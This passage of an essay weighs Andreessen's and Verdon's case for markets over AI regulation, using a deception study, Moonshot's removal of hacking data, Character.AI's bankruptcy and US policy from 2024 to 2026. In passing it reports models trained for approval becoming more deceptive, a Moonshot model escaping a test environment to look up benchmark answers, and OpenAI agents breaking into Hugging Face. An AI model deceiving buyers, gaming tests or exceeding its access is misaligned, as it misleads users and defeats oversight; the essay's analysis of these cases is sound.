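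El and Zou also showed some of the sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The simulated customers' preferences therefore bear some relation to human ones, but these people weren't spending money either. The study is good evidence that training for approval can make a model more deceptive, but weak evidence about how much deception buyers in a real market would tolerate.

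### Buyers who rewarded reliability and restraint

Verdon was thinking mainly of business customers, who are harder to flatter. A company can run the code an AI system writes and see whether it works. It may also have to pay for the system's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

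AI companies advertise reliability to such customers. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that the share of false claims on a stress test had fallen to 8.3%, from 23.4% for the previous model (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The test was Moonshot's own, but a company wouldn't advertise accuracy if it thought buyers didn't care about it.

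Consumers also sometimes act on values. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide ChatGPT for classified work instead. Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use, recorded a 295% jump in US uninstalls of ChatGPT the next day. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls were about three times the previous month's average.

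Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up during the following week, as Michigan Public reported in *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that Claude's mobile apps had 11.3 million daily users on 2 March, up from about 5 million at the start of February.

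Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "applaudable" that a company had stood up to the government over its ethics (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An accelerationist could add that customers rewarded the safeguards while the government was trying to remove them. This is probably the best real-world evidence for the market view.

This evidence has limits, however. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so it may have lost only a small fraction of them even when uninstalls tripled. The president had just attacked Anthropic in public, which gave a less familiar app a lot of free publicity, and the download figures don't distinguish people who admired its stand from people who had only now heard of it. The dispute was also front-page news, so users could see what each company had agreed to, whereas nobody outside a company can see how much weight it gives to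 thumbs-up clicks. The Pentagon was a customer too, and it took its business to a competitor because it didn't like Anthropic's terms.

### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, giving up some capability for safety. It did this because it planned to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Removing the material is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, although someone with enough computing power could put the knowledge back.

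The decision lowered Moonshot's score on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3%, so the public still received a far more capable hacking tool than before.

Buyers probably didn't drive this decision. Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, which is a concern about the public rather than its customers. Some customers, such as security teams looking for vulnerabilities in their own software, would have preferred the stronger version. The company also had reasons to want a better reputation with governments. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Reputation is a kind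 of market force, and a defender of markets could fairly say that Moonshot acted without a rule requiring it to.

Moonshot also gave up fairly little by deleting the hacking skills. K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding, which many more customers pay for. But according to Moonshot, an open-weight model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the hacking test. Anyone who wanted the deleted skills could download DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's restraint does little for the public unless its competitors follow.

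### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI let people create chatbot characters and talk to them for as long as they liked, and was very popular with teenagers. In 2023 a16z, Andreessen's firm, led a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1 billion. Families later sued, claiming the app had contributed to their children's suicides, and regulators pressed for age checks. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. On the face of it, the market worked as Andreessen says it does, by forcing a bad seller to close.

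Character.AI's accounts point to a different cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the court papers, along with figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Computing costs fell to about $7 million a month in 2026, which was still more than it had ever earned in a month, even before staff and legal costs. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

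The product's dangers do not seem to have driven customers away. The company told the court that it had "a large and engaged user base", but those users brought in too little money. The families who sued considered that engagement part of the harm.

Lawsuits and regulators had more influence on how the product behaved. In November 2025, under pressure from both, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a change its teenage users had not asked for. The legal trouble probably hurt the company's finances too, because it was losing millions every month and depended on new investors, who dislike unsettled claims over children's deaths. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without saying which mattered most.

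In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) argues that many AI companies have costs like these. OpenAI and Anthropic cover them by repeatedly raising money, and Google and Meta can also draw on their advertising revenue. If Koebler is right, a company with equally harmful chatbots and richer backers would still be in business.

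## Why they trust regulators less than markets

Despite cases like Character.AI, Andreessen and Verdon expect government to make AI worse on the whole. Both think officials know too little to steer the technology and large companies will end up writing the rules. Verdon also thinks regulation eliminates useful variety, and that a government colluding with a few AI companies is a more likely disaster than a runaway AI.

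### What officials can know

The manifesto relies here on the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, which is that no central body can gather the scattered information that prices reflect. In Hayek's 1945 example, when a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although very few of them have heard about the mine. To get the same result, a planner would have to find out how badly each manufacturer needed its tin. Andreessen concludes that "The center, abstracted away from both the buyer and the seller, knows nothing."

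Verdon has a more mathematical version. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* he complains that regulators rely on "low-order models". A first-order model assumes that twice as much of a rule has twice the effect, and a second-order model adds one correction for the effect levelling off or speeding up. Neither captures the many ways people change their plans in response. Even a much better model would fail, he argues, because society is chaotic, so small errors in what anyone knows about it grow exponentially. An error of $\delta_0$ today becomes, after time $t$, roughly

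$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where the growth rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If errors double every year, an estimate that is off by 1% now will be off by 64% in six years. Verdon told Fridman that anyone who could forecast such a system well "would be very rich trading on the stock market".

Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, calls the manifesto a credo and counts 113 uses of "we believe". Hayek's own faith in markets was more limited. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, and he acknowledged that prices don't deal with factory smoke, because the damage falls on people other than the factory's owner. He objected to planners deciding what everyone should produce. An official can require AI companies to report dangerous accidents without knowing how much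 of each product the country wants.

Hayek's argument also fits AI safety poorly because it assumes that knowledge is spread among many people, whereas a few companies hold most of the information that matters for safety. Users of ChatGPT didn't know how much weight OpenAI gave to their thumbs-up clicks, and they couldn't have learned it from the subscription price. An official can at least demand that the companies disclose such information.

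Chaos rules out detailed forecasts, but people can still take some precautions. Engineers can build a roof to survive a bad storm even though nobody can predict the weather on a given day thirty years from now. If Verdon is right that nobody can foresee what AI will do to society, that seems to be a reason to take extra care with irreversible steps.

Techno-optimists and accelerationists have a good case against detailed rules about how to build AI. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The size of a training run was always a crude guide to danger, and it became less reliable as companies learned to make smaller models more capable.

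### Baptists and Bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) divides people who call for AI regulation into Baptists and Bootleggers, a pairing the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was destroying society, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, while his Bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. He thinks the Bootleggers always win, so the rules end up serving the established firms they were meant to restrain, which is known as regulatory capture.

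His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now "much, much larger". The four largest American banks did grow in dollar terms, from about $7.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to about $11 trillion at the end of 2022, shortly before he wrote. But the economy grew faster, so their assets fell from nearly half of annual GDP to a little over two-fifths. Some of the growth also came before the Act, when Bank of America took over Merrill Lynch in January 2009.

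The decline in new banks is better evidence for him. Americans used to found more than a hundred banks a year, and after 2010 they founded almost none. Two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated in 2014 that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of that decline anyway. Regulation could still have caused up to a quarter of it, which is a real harm, though a much smaller one than a takeover by the big banks.

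A safety audit that costs $5 million a year takes half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Legislators can allow for this difference, as California did in its 2025 law on advanced AI, which puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Not all big AI companies have behaved like Bootleggers. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) notes that Anthropic has asked for stronger safeguards, which a suspicious reader can put down to self-interest. But *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, helped talk President Trump out of a government testing programme for advanced models in May 2026.

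Mike Masnick points out in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. If being "paid to be doomers" is a reason to discount what safety researchers say, the same applies to Andreessen, who is paid by AI companies. He concedes that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. His two categories also leave out the possibility that an industry can capture a government by making sure it never writes any rules.

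### Variety, and what the market selects

Verdon's case for variety rests on Fisher's theorem, and it's worth working through with numbers. Take two equally large groups of AI systems. Companies keep the first group at a constant size, so it grows by a factor of 1.0 in each generation, and they run 20% more of the second each time, a factor of 1.2. Mean fitness $\bar{w}$ is 1.1. Each group lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. In one generation the mean rises by

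$$\Delta \bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}} = \frac{0.01}{1.1} \approx 0.009.$$

A direct count gives the same answer. The second group now makes up 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%, of the total, so the new mean is about 1.109.

But fitness only counts copies. Suppose the first group consists of candid chatbots, each doing its user 10 units of good, and the second consists of flattering ones that each do 5 units of harm. Average benefit starts at 2.5. After one generation it is

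$$0.455 \times 10 - 0.545 \times 5 \approx 1.8.$$

Fitness went up and people became worse off. A more general result, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, covers any trait $z$ that copies inherit unchanged:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance is positive when the systems that spread fastest also have more of the trait, and negative when they have less. Here it is −0.75, and dividing by 1.1 gives the fall of about 0.7. If $z$ is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance, which gives Fisher's formula. So everything Verdon wants from the market depends on the sign of that covariance, which is positive only if the AI that people buy is also the AI that is good for them. Fisher's theorem doesn't determine that sign. It is probably positive for business customers who test what they buy, but it may well not be for lonely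 people choosing an AI companion.

Selection also reduces the variety it depends on. After 20 generations, the faster group has about 97% of the market and the variance has fallen to a tenth of its original level. Verdon's argument therefore depends on a constant supply of new competitors, which a government may help provide by breaking up monopolies.

### Concentration and open models

Verdon worries most about a government-backed AI cartel, which he told Fridman "could have absolute power over the people". He calls a future where only an oligopoly and the state have AI "the darkest timeline", and he wants a "separation of AI and state".

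His model is quantum error correction, which he worked on as a physicist. Quantum bits are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over many of them, and no single fault can destroy it. People are fragile too, because they "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". If a handful of them control AI, whoever corrupts that handful controls AI too. He pointed to OpenAI, where a few board members had nearly brought down the company weeks before the interview. This is his most persuasive argument because it relies on how people have behaved with too much power, and there are many examples of that.

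He proposes open models as the safeguard. He says no company can dominate the market if free models stay close behind the best commercial ones, a situation he calls "a near equilibrium of capabilities".

By one measure, his condition nearly held at the end of 2026. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

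Whether three months is a small gap depends on how fast AI is improving. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months behind can handle tasks only

$$2^{-3/3.6} \approx 0.56$$

times as long as the leader can. If progress were half as fast, the figure would be 0.75. So open models could keep the same distance in months while falling further behind in what they can do.

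METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Verdon, however, told Fridman that he didn't believe in a "fast takeoff", because AI progress is "just one big exponential". In exponential growth, capability $x$ grows in proportion to itself, $dx/dt = ax$, so the doubling time never changes. In the hyperbolic growth that he rejects, $dx/dt = ax^2$, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and $x$ becomes infinite at a finite date. The speed-up METR found means that the doubling time has changed, though it doesn't prove that growth is hyperbolic.

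Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people expect AI to train more powerful successors without human help as soon as summer 2027. If the leading company does this first, three months might be enough for it to pull far ahead of its competitors.

The measured gap probably also understates the real one, because Raschka compared models on public sale and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house, such as the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. People who download a model also need computing power to run it at scale. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once in that test, which no one working from home could afford.

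Open models are also dangerous because criminals can download them and use them with nobody watching. If these models trail the leading ones by about seven months in hacking, criminals will be able to download in about seven months the abilities that a leading company sells with safeguards today. Verdon accepts that risk to avoid a cartel. Someone who thinks a cartel is less likely, or an attack on a power grid more likely, could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

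### The rules they do accept

Andreessen accepts laws against harmful uses of AI. He agrees that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but answers that hacking, bank theft and bioweapons are already crimes. He adds, "And if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use." In a July 2024 podcast that Techdirt quotes, his business partner Ben Horowitz similarly argued that outlawing AI because of what it might become would be like outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour.

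Cars are a mixed precedent for waiting to regulate. Federal safety standards for them took effect in 1968, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. The country survived the wait and learned from the crashes which rules it needed, but many people died first. Waiting is much harder to defend for a technology whose first serious accident could be its worst.

Prosecutors also need a person who committed a crime. The main American hacking statute covers people who break into a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face. Liability might cover such a case, but Andreessen's essay relies on prosecution.

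The essay ends with a five-point plan. Big companies and startups should build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors. Open-source AI should face "no regulatory barriers". Governments should work with companies to use AI defensively, for example against cyberattacks and disease. The United States should use its companies, scientists and government "in concert" to beat China. This last point is hard to reconcile with Verdon's separation of AI and state.

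Vitalik Buterin likes technology and fears concentrated power as much as Verdon does. But in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that companies trying to maximise profit will not automatically develop the technologies that protect people, so somebody has to choose them deliberately. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the d stands mainly for defence.

One of his examples is cleaner indoor air, which would slow epidemics. Say an air filter costs a landlord $1,000 and prevents $600 worth of illness among the tenants and $900 among people the tenants would have infected. The filter is worth $1,500 in total, but the landlord loses $400 by installing it even if the tenants pay the full $600 it is worth to them. The profit motive works better for cybersecurity, because a company that buys it mostly protects itself, and plenty of businesses make money selling it.

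Buterin also prefers defence for a political reason. Islands and mountains, which are easy to defend, have tended to produce freer societies than open steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He hopes that easier protection would let people stay free without handing power to a strong ruler.

### The policy record, 2024 to 2026

Andreessen and his allies have had a good deal of influence over American policy since 2024. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) promised in *The Little Tech Agenda* to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their other views. They backed Trump that month, after a three-hour dinner at which they discussed his promise to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. In August 2025, their firm, a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a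 political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

The testing programme that Trump abandoned in May 2026 was voluntary. Lawfare reported that opponents had warned it could turn into compulsory licensing and give China the lead in AI. Lawfare itself considered the plan about as mild as a serious response could be.

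On 2 June Trump signed a replacement. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), its main parts gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for companies to consult the government before releasing a model, and directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack. The second part is close to what Andreessen asked for in 2023. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that, under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS took the order as proof that accelerationists were still in charge.

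Ten days later, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Dean Ball had called the voluntary scheme a licensing system in disguise from the start, and he wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that events had proved him right.

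Constantin reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) that some of the executives who had supported deregulation now thought this was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the libertarian Adam Thierer worried about what would happen to companies that politicians disliked.

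The deregulators may have brought this on themselves. Masnick thinks they only ever wanted access to power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, regrets that years went by without anyone preparing a formal procedure. On the other side, people who had warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing could say that it did so in less than a month.

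They were right about that, but their remedy didn't work. They had opposed even mild formal schemes, and when a model frightened officials, the officials acted anyway, without a settled procedure. For a few weeks the White House decided which companies could use the best AI, an arrangement close to the one Verdon fears most. Andreessen had backed the president responsible. A statute with published criteria would have given Anthropic a basis for arguing its case. In November Anthropic released a newer Fable model to the general public.

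The debate is now about who should write the rules. Hashim and colleagues describe new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, and a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would set a federal minimum. Leading the Future wants a single national standard instead. Verdon's preference for variety ought to put him on the side of the states, since he told Fridman he wants competition among governments as well as companies, and the *Notes* look forward to an "archipelago" of small jurisdictions competing for members. The obvious objection is that a company selling one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, so that state's rules can end up applying everywhere.
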